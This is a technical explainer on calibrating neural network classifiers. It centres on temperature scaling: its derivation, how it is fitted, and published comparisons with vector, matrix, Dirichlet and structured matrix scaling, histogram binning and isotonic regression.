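The amount of pretraining data did not explain why some families were better calibrated. For one BiT model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with about 13 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. Longer pretraining did have an effect, similar to that seen in the 2017 training run but smaller. In a larger BiT model, it reduced classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture caused the gaps between families, because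 neither size nor pretraining could account for them. However, the families also differ in their training recipes, which could contribute to the gaps.

### Refine, then calibrate

If accuracy and calibration are best at different points in training, any single stopping point is a compromise. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues tracked the two parts of NLL, calibration error and refinement error, while an 18-layer ResNet learned CIFAR-10. Calibration error reached its minimum first. Refinement error, which reflects how well the network separates the classes, kept falling for some time. Practitioners usually keep the version with the lowest loss on held-out data, but in this run that version had neither the lowest calibration error nor the lowest refinement error.

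They explain the split with a simple model of two classes whose inputs follow bell curves of the same shape. Two numbers describe a linear classifier of such data. Its level of expertise depends on how well the direction of its weights matches the ideal direction, and its level of confidence depends on the overall size of the weights. Refinement error depends only on expertise, while calibration error is zero when the two levels are equal. Training changes both levels without necessarily keeping them equal, but rescaling the weights afterwards can make them equal without affecting expertise. For a linear classifier, this rescaling is the same as temperature scaling.

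Berta and colleagues therefore propose to train for refinement alone and calibrate at the end. After every epoch, the user fits a temperature on held-out data and records the loss after rescaling. The user then keeps the network and temperature from the epoch where this loss is lowest. They tested the procedure with two networks on three image datasets, training each combination ten times. It generally gave a lower test NLL than the usual stopping rule followed by temperature scaling. It also helped on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but results on smaller datasets were noisier, since a small held-out set makes it easier to choose the wrong epoch.

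Calibration error does not always reach its minimum before refinement error. Berta and colleagues also analysed logistic regression with a weight penalty, where relaxing the penalty is analogous to training for longer. When only a few input features are informative, refinement error reaches its minimum first. Choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the loss whichever minimum came first, by up to 25% when the two were far apart.

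The same reasoning may explain why large models are often fairly well calibrated after pretraining. A model that sees each example only once has little chance to grow more confident about examples it has already fitted. Fine-tuning usually involves several passes through a smaller dataset, and Berta and colleagues warn that this can make the model overconfident again.

### Current models err in both directions

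Newer networks are not always overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). Correcting underconfidence takes a temperature below 1 rather than above it.

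Some training methods lower confidence. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the true class with a lower value such as 0.9 and spreads the rest over all the classes. Raising the confidence much above 0.9 then increases the training loss, so the logits stop growing. A network that gives new images a confidence of 0.9 and classifies 95% of them correctly is underconfident. Minderer and colleagues trained otherwise similar networks with different amounts of label smoothing and confirmed that it reduces confidence. The one strongly underconfident family in their survey was the only one trained with label smoothing. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, tends to have the same effect at high strength, according to *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025).

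Hekler and colleagues list such methods, architecture and pretraining data among the possible causes of the underconfidence they found, but they did not test each one separately. The ImageNet results also didn't carry over to medical images. When they fine-tuned four of the architectures on four sets of medical images, the convolutional networks, old and new, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers.

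Researchers have described CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, both as well calibrated and as severely underconfident. CLIP classifies an image by measuring its similarity to short texts such as "a photo of a cat", so it needs no training examples for the task. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of CLIP as well calibrated. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports probabilities so nearly equal across classes that they are almost useless as confidences.

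The difference arises because Li, Zhao and colleagues applied the softmax to CLIP's raw similarities, which range from −1 to 1, while the usual procedure first multiplies them by a fixed number. Without the multiplier, and with 100 classes, even a similarity of 1 for one class and −1 for all the others gives a confidence of only about 0.07.

Adapting CLIP to a task often worsens its calibration. Sharifdeen and colleagues found that versions whose text prompts had been tuned on 16 labelled images per class were underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) examined methods that adapt the model to unlabelled images as they arrive. On four variants of ImageNet, unadapted CLIP averaged 57.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.050. One adaptation method raised accuracy to 59.8% and ECE to 0.121, and another raised them to 63.2% and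 0.285.

Results are just as mixed for vision-language models that answer questions in text. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), four such models had ECEs between 0.17 and 0.58 on one difficult benchmark when they answered directly. Writing out their reasoning first worsened the calibration of their answer probabilities in most settings. One model's ECE on mathematics questions with pictures rose from 0.047 to 0.200.

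*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports ECEs of about 0.02 to 0.12 under most image conditions, but about 0.6 in very low light. The ECEs are low in the other conditions because the models are confident and correct on nearly all of those images. A model that is nearly certain of almost every answer will have a low ECE on easy questions and a high one on hard questions, so its ECE on one dataset is a poor guide to its ECE on another.

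## Temperature scaling

An overconfident network produces gaps between its logits that are too wide for how often it is right. Temperature scaling narrows them by dividing every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T)]

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. For the cat photograph, with logits 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. Other temperatures give these probabilities:

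| T | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

All three probabilities approach one third as T grows, and the probability of "cat" approaches 1 as T shrinks towards zero. Most temperatures that calibrate image classifiers are between 1 and 3, whereas ODIN, a detection method covered later, uses temperatures up to 1,000.

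A user can also start from the probabilities instead of the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe temperature scaling as raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. At T = 2 this means taking square roots. The roots of the cat photograph's three probabilities are 0.92, 0.34 and 0.20, and dividing each by their sum, 1.46, gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 again.

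### Fitting the temperature

The network is trained as usual, with T = 1. The user then runs it once over a calibration set, stores the logits and the true labels, and searches for the temperature that gives the lowest NLL. The user divides the logits of every new input by this temperature. According to Guo and colleagues, the calibration set can be the same held-out data used to choose training settings. They assume that the set comes from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use.

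A small case can be solved by hand. Suppose a two-class network makes ten predictions on the calibration set, each with a gap of 3 between its two logits, and eight are right. Its confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 0.95, but its accuracy is 0.80. If q is the confidence after scaling, the average NLL is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.8, because NLL is a proper scoring rule. The remaining step is to find the temperature that gives this confidence. Setting 1 / (1 + e^(−3/T)) equal to 0.8 gives e^(3/T) = 4, so T = 3 / ln 4, or about 2.16. Temperatures on either side do worse:

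| T | Confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 2.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

In a real calibration set, the gaps vary across inputs, so no such formula exists and a computer has to search for T.

Temperature scaling minimizes NLL to correct the miscalibration that minimizing NLL caused during training. Mattei and Loureiro explain that a large network can overfit its training examples, while a single temperature fitted to held-out examples is very unlikely to overfit.

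### Why there is one best temperature

The search is easy if we work with β = 1/T, the inverse temperature. For one example with true class y, the loss is

log[exp(βz₁) + … + exp(βzₙ)] − βz_y.

The slope of the loss with respect to β is the average of the logits, weighted by the rescaled probabilities, minus the logit of the true class. The second derivative is the variance of the logits under those same probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro use this to prove that the loss is convex in β, since a variance is never negative. A search over β therefore can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. The loss is not convex in T. In the hand-worked case, it rises from 0.50 at the best temperature and levels off below 0.69 as T increases, and a convex curve can't level off after rising.

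The average slope is zero at the minimum, so the average logit of the true class equals the average probability-weighted logit. If each of the ten predictions above has logits of 3 and 0, the true class has an average logit of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The average probability-weighted logit is 2.86 at T = 1 and 2.4 at T = 2.16.

Equivalently, the observed NLL must equal the NLL we would expect if labels occurred with the rescaled probabilities, which is the average entropy of the rescaled predictions. Before scaling, the ten predictions have an expected NLL of 0.19 and an observed NLL of 0.65. At T = 2.16, both are 0.50.

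As Guo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, the entropy of its unscaled outputs fell steadily and the best temperature rose. They also proved that temperature scaling has the highest total entropy of all the ways to assign probabilities that satisfy the condition on the average logits. In that sense, it adds no more confidence than the condition requires.

The fit fails if the network classifies the whole calibration set correctly, because NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero and confidence approaches 1. For example, with ten right answers out of ten and a logit gap of 3, NLL is 0.049 at T = 1 and 0.0025 at T = 0.5. A single error prevents this failure, because the loss on a wrong answer grows without limit as T shrinks.

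A fitted temperature of zero probably means the calibration set is too small, although zero would be right for a network that never errs. A network with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 examples, and a 0.6% chance on 100. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1 so that scaling cannot raise confidence, but this would also prevent it from correcting underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt. They also suggest adding a slight penalty or smoothing to the fit, as Berta and colleagues did in *Rethinking Early Stopping*.

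### Matching average confidence to accuracy

An alternative to using NLL is to choose the temperature at which the average confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy, as Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) do in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*. Average confidence falls steadily as T rises, from 1 towards one divided by the number of classes. So exactly one temperature fits any accuracy between those limits, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the search range.

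For the ten identical predictions above, expectation consistency also gives 2.16. The two criteria can disagree when the gaps vary. Suppose a two-class network makes ten predictions with a gap of 4, of which nine are right, and ten with a gap of 1, of which six are right:

| Criterion | T | Confidence at gap 4 | Confidence at gap 1 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
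| Lowest NLL | 1.89 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Expectation consistency | 2.02 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The overall accuracy is 0.75. The slope of the NLL weights each prediction's error in confidence by its logit gap, so here the predictions with wide gaps count four times as much as the others. Expectation consistency counts all predictions equally.

On real images, the choice of criterion made little difference. Clarté and colleagues compared minimizing NLL with expectation consistency on eight combinations of network and dataset, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The fitted temperatures ranged from 1.07 to 2.28, and the two criteria gave temperatures within 0.14 of each other in every case. For one CIFAR-100 network, minimizing NLL gave T = 2.14 and cut ECE from 19.9% to 5.3%, while expectation consistency gave T = 2.28 and an ECE of 4.8%. Expectation consistency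 never gave a higher ECE than minimizing NLL, but its largest advantage was half a percentage point.

Clarté and colleagues found larger differences between the two criteria on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. Minimizing NLL amounts to assuming that labels follow the softmax curve, and when they did, the two criteria gave almost the same ECE. When the true probability instead jumped in steps from 0 to one half to 1, the temperatures differed by about 30% with 20 training examples per input dimension, and expectation consistency calibrated better. The researchers could not explain why the criteria agree so closely on real networks.

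Neither criterion gives the temperature with the lowest ECE, at least for the CIFAR-10 network whose ECE they plotted against T. They did not see this as a defect, because ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

### What a higher temperature does to uncertainty

Raising the temperature always makes an individual prediction less certain, unless all its logits are equal. The entropy of the cat photograph's probabilities is 0.52 at T = 1 and 0.91 at T = 2, and approaches 1.10, the maximum for three classes, as T grows. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the slope of the entropy with respect to β = 1/T is −β times the variance of the logits, so entropy never falls when T rises.

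As T rises, the largest probability never increases, and neither does the sum of the k largest, for any k. Mathematicians call this relation between two lists of probabilities majorization. Most reasonable measures of uncertainty are consistent with majorization, so they, like entropy, never decrease as T rises.

Temperature scaling also changes the original probabilities as little as possible for a given amount of uncertainty. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, and we want an entropy of 0.9. Of all the lists of probabilities with that entropy, the closest to the original is 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62, which a temperature of about 2.7 produces. Closest here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities to the new ones. Mattei and Loureiro trace versions of this result back to the 1970s, and to older work in statistical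 physics.

These guarantees hold for each input separately and can fail for averages. Suppose a network labels 50 photographs as cats with a logit gap of 6 and 50 as dogs with a gap of 3. The average probability of cat is 0.52 at T = 1 but 0.57 at T = 3, because the dog predictions move further towards one half than the cat predictions. Estimating the share of cats by averaging these probabilities would therefore give a less even split at the higher temperature. The guarantees can also fail for whole texts when a language model applies a temperature to each word-piece in turn, a different use of temperature that a later section covers.

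### Why the predicted class never changes

Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. More flexible corrections can change the prediction. Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by its own factor and adds a constant for that class. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat and 3 for dog, the factors are 1 for cat and 1.5 for dog, and the constants are zero. The logit for dog rises to 4.5, and the prediction changes from cat to dog. Matrix scaling computes each new logit from a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus a constant.

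Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear type that keeps the top class for every possible list of logits. The argument uses ties:

1. If all logits are zero, every class ties for first place and must still tie afterwards. The added constants must therefore be equal, and the softmax cancels them.
2. Take a case where cat, dog and fox all have a logit of 1, and another where only cat and fox do and dog has 0. Cat and fox must tie in both cases, and only dog's logit has changed. Dog's logit must therefore contribute equally to the new logits of cat and fox. The same reasoning applies to every class.
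3. Each class's logit may contribute more to its own new logit than to the others. When all classes tie at 1 they must still tie afterwards, which is possible only if this extra contribution, β, is the same for every class.
4. The contributions that all classes share cancel in the softmax, leaving each logit multiplied by β. This must be positive, or the highest logit would no longer win. It is the inverse temperature.

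A matrix might still leave every predicted class unchanged on a particular dataset. But a correction more flexible than a single temperature must be nonlinear to guarantee this for all inputs.

### From Cox and Platt to neural networks

The earliest use of temperature scaling that Mattei and Loureiro know of is a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox, which checks predicted probabilities against yes-or-no outcomes. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, describe the test as a logistic regression whose slope measures "spread". A slope above 1 means the predicted probabilities "do not vary enough", and a slope below 1 means they "vary too much". If the regression has no added constant, the slope is 1/T. In the hand-worked case it is 0.46, so the probabilities vary too much.

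Medical researchers now call this number the calibration slope, and Stevens and Poppe think the name misleads them. Of 33 validation papers from 2016 and 2017, 17 used it as their only measure of calibration. But every prediction can be too high even when the slope is 1. Stevens and Poppe added 30 mm Hg to every prediction of a blood-pressure equation, which made it useless, and its slope stayed at 1.015. For the same reason, a classifier with a fitted temperature of 1 can still be miscalibrated.

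In 1999 John Platt proposed a correction for support vector machines, classifiers that return a score f instead of a probability. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, give the formula as

P(yes) = 1 / [1 + exp(Af + B)],

with A and B chosen to minimize NLL. For a two-class network, where f is the gap between the logits, temperature scaling is the special case with B = 0 and A = −1/T.

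Platt also softened the labels. With N examples of "yes", the target for each is (N + 1)/(N + 2) instead of 1, so with ten examples each target is 0.92. This keeps the fitted probabilities from going to 0 or 1 when the score separates the classes perfectly, the same failure that sends T to zero. Lin and colleagues proved that Platt's fitting problem is convex, but found that his published algorithm could fail to find the solution. On one dataset it caused an average of 589 numerical overflows per fit, even after they fixed a bug in it, while their replacement caused none.

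Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, tested Platt's method on several kinds of classifier and found that the neural networks of the time were already well calibrated. Guo and colleagues reported that the networks of 2017 were poorly calibrated, and reduced Platt's method to a single parameter for any number of classes. They called this temperature scaling because the same formula in statistical physics gives the probability that a system at temperature T is in a state with energy −z.

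### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of network and dataset. Fifteen used image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and sets of images showing 200 bird species, 196 types of car, or house numbers. The other four used news articles or film reviews. They fitted each correction on held-out data, such as 5,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet, and measured ECE with 15 bins on a separate test set.

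Besides vector and matrix scaling, Guo and colleagues tried histogram binning, described earlier, and two extensions of it. Isotonic regression also chooses the bin boundaries, while ensuring that the new probabilities never fall as the original ones rise. Bayesian Binning into Quantiles averages over many possible sets of bins. With more than two classes, they applied these three binning methods to one class at a time and then rescaled the results to sum to 1, which can change the predicted class.

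Here are the ECEs, in percent, for six of the 19 combinations:

| Data and network | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | – | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 | 4.29 |
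| 20 News, text network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 | 5.52 |
| Reuters, text network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.15 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was Reuters, a set of news articles in eight categories, where ECE rose from 0.85% to 0.91%. That network was already well calibrated, and a change of 0.06 percentage points on 2,189 test articles is too small to mean much. NLL on Reuters improved slightly, from 0.102 to 0.099.

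In Guo and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image cases and in none of the four text cases. They wrote that it beat every other method on images, but histogram binning did better on the car and house-number datasets and on one CIFAR-10 network.

The binning methods, however, often reduced accuracy while achieving a low ECE. On ImageNet, histogram binning reduced the ECE of the 152-layer ResNet but raised its classification error from 22.3% to 48.1%, an increase few users would accept for a better ECE. Temperature scaling left the error at 22.3%. It also had a lower NLL than all three binning methods in all 19 cases. This comparison somewhat favours temperature scaling, which is fitted by minimizing NLL, whereas histogram binning and isotonic regression minimize squared error.

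Matrix scaling failed because it had too many parameters for the data. With CIFAR-100's 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters, which were fitted on only 5,000 images. It raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49% and its classification error from 27.8% to 38.8%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it has about a million parameters, and the fit did not converge. Later researchers made matrix scaling competitive by penalizing large departures from a simple solution, as the next section describes.

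Vector scaling has 200 parameters on CIFAR-100 and did about as well as temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues found that the factors it learned were nearly the same for every class, so they amounted to roughly a single temperature. Vector scaling also took at least 100 times as long to fit as temperature scaling, which found T in about ten steps and a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware.

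Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration in these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that a correction with very few parameters could remove most of it. Nobody has fully explained why. Mattei and Loureiro call the question wide open because, even in very simple cases, the ideal correction is usually nonlinear and no single temperature can reproduce it exactly.

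## What one temperature cannot correct

Changing the temperature moves every confidence in the same direction, so it cannot correct a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Suppose a two-class network makes ten predictions with a logit gap of 3, of which eight are right, and ten with a gap of 1, of which nine are right:

| | Gap of 3 | Gap of 1 | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
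| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Confidence at T = 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Confidence at T = 1.5 (lowest NLL) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Confidence with a separate temperature for each group | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The first group needs a temperature of 2.16 and the second needs 0.46. The best joint temperature, about 1.5, brings the first group's confidence closer to its accuracy but moves the second group's further away, and ECE stays at 0.16. The fit weights errors by the logit gap, so an error of 0.08 at a gap of 3 balances an error of 0.24 at a gap of 1.

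Real networks show the same kind of variation. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) found that the difference between confidence and accuracy varied widely across one network's predictions on CIFAR-10. A fitted temperature above 1 still lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers alike.

### Overlapping classes

A temperature can fail even if the person choosing it knows the true probabilities, as Chidambaram and Ge (2023) proved in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. In their simplest case, each input is a single number and the classes come in pairs. Each class's inputs are spread evenly over an interval, and the two intervals in a pair partly overlap. An input in the overlap is equally likely to belong to either class, so the correct probabilities are one half for each of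 those two classes and zero for the rest.

The theorem assumes that the network has fitted its training set closely. At each training example, the labelled class's logit is much higher than the other logits, which are close to one another. The labelled class's logit must also change little immediately around most examples. Where the two classes overlap, such a network is confident in one class near some examples and in the other class near others.

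Suppose there are 100 classes, and an input lies where two of them overlap, so each of the two has a true probability of 0.5. The network gives one of them a high logit and gives the other 99 classes the same lower logit. The best temperature gives the top class a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally, so the second plausible class gets 0.005 instead of 0.5. A higher temperature would raise that probability, but it would raise the probability of each of the 98 impossible classes by the same amount. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones is 2.3 here, and would be 3.5 with 1,000 classes.

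Chidambaram and Ge show that the average divergence grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes, and that this lower bound is higher when the classes overlap more. Giving every class the same probability produces an error that grows at the same rate, so they describe the scaled network as asymptotically no better than random. The result extends to inputs of any dimension if the classes are about equally common and a fixed share of them overlap with a few others. They also prove that a variant of Mixup keeps the error below a constant if non-overlapping classes are far enough apart.

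This error measure is stricter than calibration because it compares each input's prediction with that input's true probabilities. In the 100-class example, the top class is calibrated because it has a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time.

The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. Chidambaram and Ge trained a network to separate two bell-shaped clouds of points in 300 dimensions, then fitted a temperature on held-out data. The scaled network's test NLL rose from 0.26 when the clouds barely overlapped to 4.30 when they almost coincided, while ordinary Mixup without a temperature reached only 0.82. But a very high temperature gives both classes a probability of one half, for an NLL of 0.69, and a correctly fitted temperature should not do much worse, so the fit probably failed. Chidambaram and Ge followed the implementation by Guo and colleagues. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues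 (2025) found a convergence problem in that implementation, described in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, which has since been fixed.

### When people disagree about the label

If 60 of 100 people call a photograph a cat and 40 call it a dog, a majority vote labels it "cat". On a calibration set full of such photographs, a network that always answers "cat" makes no mistakes. Fitting the temperature to these labels therefore pushes the network's confidence towards 1, although only 60% of people agree with its answer.

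Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured this effect on two datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI has 100 human labels for each of its ambiguous sentence pairs, marking whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For nine combinations of model and data, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the spread of human labels, then used the Brier score to compare both with the human labels of other examples. In all nine cases, the temperature fitted to the spread was higher and scored better, by 0.002 to 0.003 on images and 0.045 to 0.134 on sentence pairs.

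These gaps come from the data used for fitting, not from having only one parameter, since a different single temperature closes them. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, showed similar gaps. Disagreement can't explain the whole effect on sentence pairs either. For one model, the temperature fitted to single labels gave an ECE of 0.241, while the one fitted to the spread gave 0.041, even though Dogah computed ECE against majority labels. If disagreement were the only problem, the temperature fitted to single labels should have done well on that measure. ChaosNLI's pairs are unusually ambiguous, so they are probably harder than the pairs used to fit that temperature.

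One label per photograph is enough to avoid the bias of majority votes, if it comes from a randomly chosen person. About 40 of every 100 photographs like the one above would then have the label "dog", and NLL would be lowest at a confidence of about 0.6.

### Correcting one probability at a time

In the opening example, the less confident answers are right more often, so no correction that preserves the order of the confidences can correct both groups. Histogram binning with one bin per group can, because it returns each group's accuracy, which is 0.90 for the less confident answers and 0.80 for the more confident ones.

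That flexibility makes the result noisy. If the true accuracy in a bin is 0.80, the accuracy of ten calibration examples will typically differ from it by about 0.13. If none of the examples in a bin belongs to a class, the method assigns that class a probability of zero, and NLL becomes infinite if a later input in that bin belongs to the class. Binning also gives the same value to all inputs in a bin, which discards any real differences between them.

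Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of the confidences, so it merges neighbouring groups when the more confident group is less accurate. In the opening example it assigns 0.85 to all 20 predictions, which is calibrated but no longer separates the groups. It can also return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Centred isotonic regression connects the middles of the merged groups with sloping lines, which removes most of the flat stretches.

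Spline calibration fits a smooth curve and penalizes its curvature. A weak penalty lets the curve follow noise in the calibration set, while a strong one forces it towards a straight line.

Another approach keeps the logistic formula and adds terms to it. Berta and colleagues show that even a simple case calls for a squared term. Suppose that the logit gap in favour of "yes" follows a bell curve in each class, and that "yes" and "no" are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of "yes" are the difference between the logarithms of the two curves, so they are a quadratic function of the gap s:

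P(yes | s) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(as² + bs + c))]

The squared term vanishes if both curves have the same width, and the constant c also vanishes if their centres are equally far from zero on opposite sides. A single temperature is exact only when both conditions hold. If the curve for "yes" has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the curve for "no" has mean −2 and standard deviation 2, the true probability of "yes" is 0.94 at a gap of 2 and 0.96 at a gap of 4, but only 0.67 at a gap of 6. It falls because the wider curve for "no" extends further into high values, although few inputs have gaps that large. A single temperature cannot reproduce this fall, because it always makes the probability rise with the gap.

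### Correcting all the classes together

A single temperature also treats every class alike. Suppose cat and dog tie for the highest logit on a group of photographs, of which 70% show dogs and 30% show cats. The two classes stay tied at every temperature. Vector scaling can add ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the dog logit, which makes dog about 2.3 times as probable as cat.

A check of only the top-class confidences can miss errors of this kind. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) applied temperature scaling to a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After scaling, a statistical test at the 1% level no longer found a calibration error in the top-class confidences. But the probabilities were systematically too high for one of the ten classes and too low for another, and a test that checked each class separately decisively rejected calibration.

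Matrix scaling also lets one class's logit affect another's. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) compares this to adding another fully connected layer to the network. Matrix scaling therefore overfits easily, as it did in the 2017 comparison. Kull and colleagues introduced Dirichlet calibration, which applies the same kind of linear layer to the log probabilities. Its form follows from assuming that the lists of probabilities within each class follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for such lists.

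To limit overfitting, Kull and colleagues penalize the constants and the weights that connect different classes. Some of those weights are useful. On photographs of house numbers, one weight raised the probability of a 2 whenever 8 had a high probability, and the network confused the two digits 26 fewer times.

Structured matrix scaling, by Berta and colleagues, adapts the penalties to the amount of data. It works in three steps:

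1. It fits a single temperature, so that the same penalties suit networks with large and small logits.
2. It adds to the rescaled logits a separate adjustment for each class, a constant for each class, and weights between classes.
3. It penalizes each of these three groups separately. The penalty increases with the number of parameters in the group and decreases as the calibration set grows.

For example, suppose there are 100 classes and 5,000 calibration examples, and each penalty is proportional to the number of parameters it covers divided by the number of examples. That ratio is 100/5,000 = 0.02 for the class adjustments and 9,900/5,000 = 1.98 for the weights between classes. With little data, the penalties keep all the additions near zero and the method reduces to temperature scaling.

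On CIFAR-100, unpenalized matrix scaling raised the test NLL of a 110-layer ResNet by 35.4, and Dirichlet calibration raised it by 0.40. Structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.608, only slightly more than the 0.602 from a single temperature. The extra parameters helped much more on LeNet-5, a small early network, where structured matrix scaling lowered NLL by 0.273 and a single temperature lowered it by 0.134. The comparison puts Dirichlet calibration at a disadvantage, because Berta and colleagues used one fixed penalty to save time, whereas Kull and colleagues recommend tuning it for each dataset. When Kull and colleagues used their own penalties, Dirichlet calibration often beat temperature scaling, even with 100 classes.

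Ensemble temperature scaling needs far fewer parameters. It takes a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and an equal probability for every class, with the weights fitted on the calibration set. Like temperature scaling, it never changes the predicted class.

### Temperatures that depend on the input

Another option is to keep temperature scaling but compute a new temperature for each input, which still leaves every predicted class unchanged.

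*Parametric ρ-Norm Scaling Calibration* (Zhang and Xie, 2025) makes the temperature rise with the overall size of the logits. The temperature is γ‖z‖ + β, where ‖z‖ is an adjustable measure of that size and γ and β are fitted positive numbers. This stops very large logits from producing near-certainty. If the logits in the opening example are the gap g and zero, the rescaled gap is g/(γg + β), which still increases with g. The method can bring the two groups close to a shared confidence of 0.85, but it can't put them in the right order.

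Zhang and Xie fit these numbers by reducing the difference between average confidence and accuracy. They warn that a flexible correction can remove this difference and still distort individual predictions, so they add a penalty for moving far from the original probabilities.

*Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts from a set of candidate classes built to contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It then searches for the temperature at which the probabilities of those classes add up to 0.90. If the set for the cat photograph contains cat and dog, their probabilities total 0.96 at T = 1. Raising the temperature to about 1.53 lowers the total to 0.90 and the confidence in cat to 0.71. The 90% rate is an average over inputs, so it does not guarantee that 0.90 is right for this photograph.

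Joy and colleagues train a small network to predict a temperature for each example. The temperature that gives the lowest loss on a single example is close to zero if the classifier's answer is right and very high if it is wrong, so the small network has to learn from held-out data which answers are likely to be wrong. It also takes the classifier's inner features as input, so it requires more access than the other methods in this section.

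### Comparing the corrections

For *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues ran dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, covering both tabular and image data. They ranked the methods by how much each improved the Brier score on test data. They also calculated each method's win rate, the share of competing methods it beats on a combination, averaged over all combinations.

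On image tasks with several classes, structured matrix scaling had a win rate of about 95%. Here are the average improvements on these 20 combinations, multiplied by 100, with negative numbers for results that got worse:

| Method | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 5.17 | 8.87 | 0.83 |
| Vector scaling | 4.83 | 8.52 | 0.62 |
| Splines | 4.39 | 7.66 | 0.35 |
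| Isotonic regression | 4.16 | 7.28 | 0.16 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.09 | 8.58 | 0 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.06 | 3.06 | −1.33 |
| Histogram binning, equal-count bins | −5.10 | 6.69 | −10.92 |
| Matrix scaling without penalties | −10.12 | −4.21 | −4.39 |

One temperature achieves about four fifths of the best method's improvement in Brier score and nearly all of its improvement in ECE. Across all the multiclass tasks, matrix scaling without penalties had a barely higher win rate than temperature scaling. A win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, so it doesn't reflect large failures like the one in the last row.

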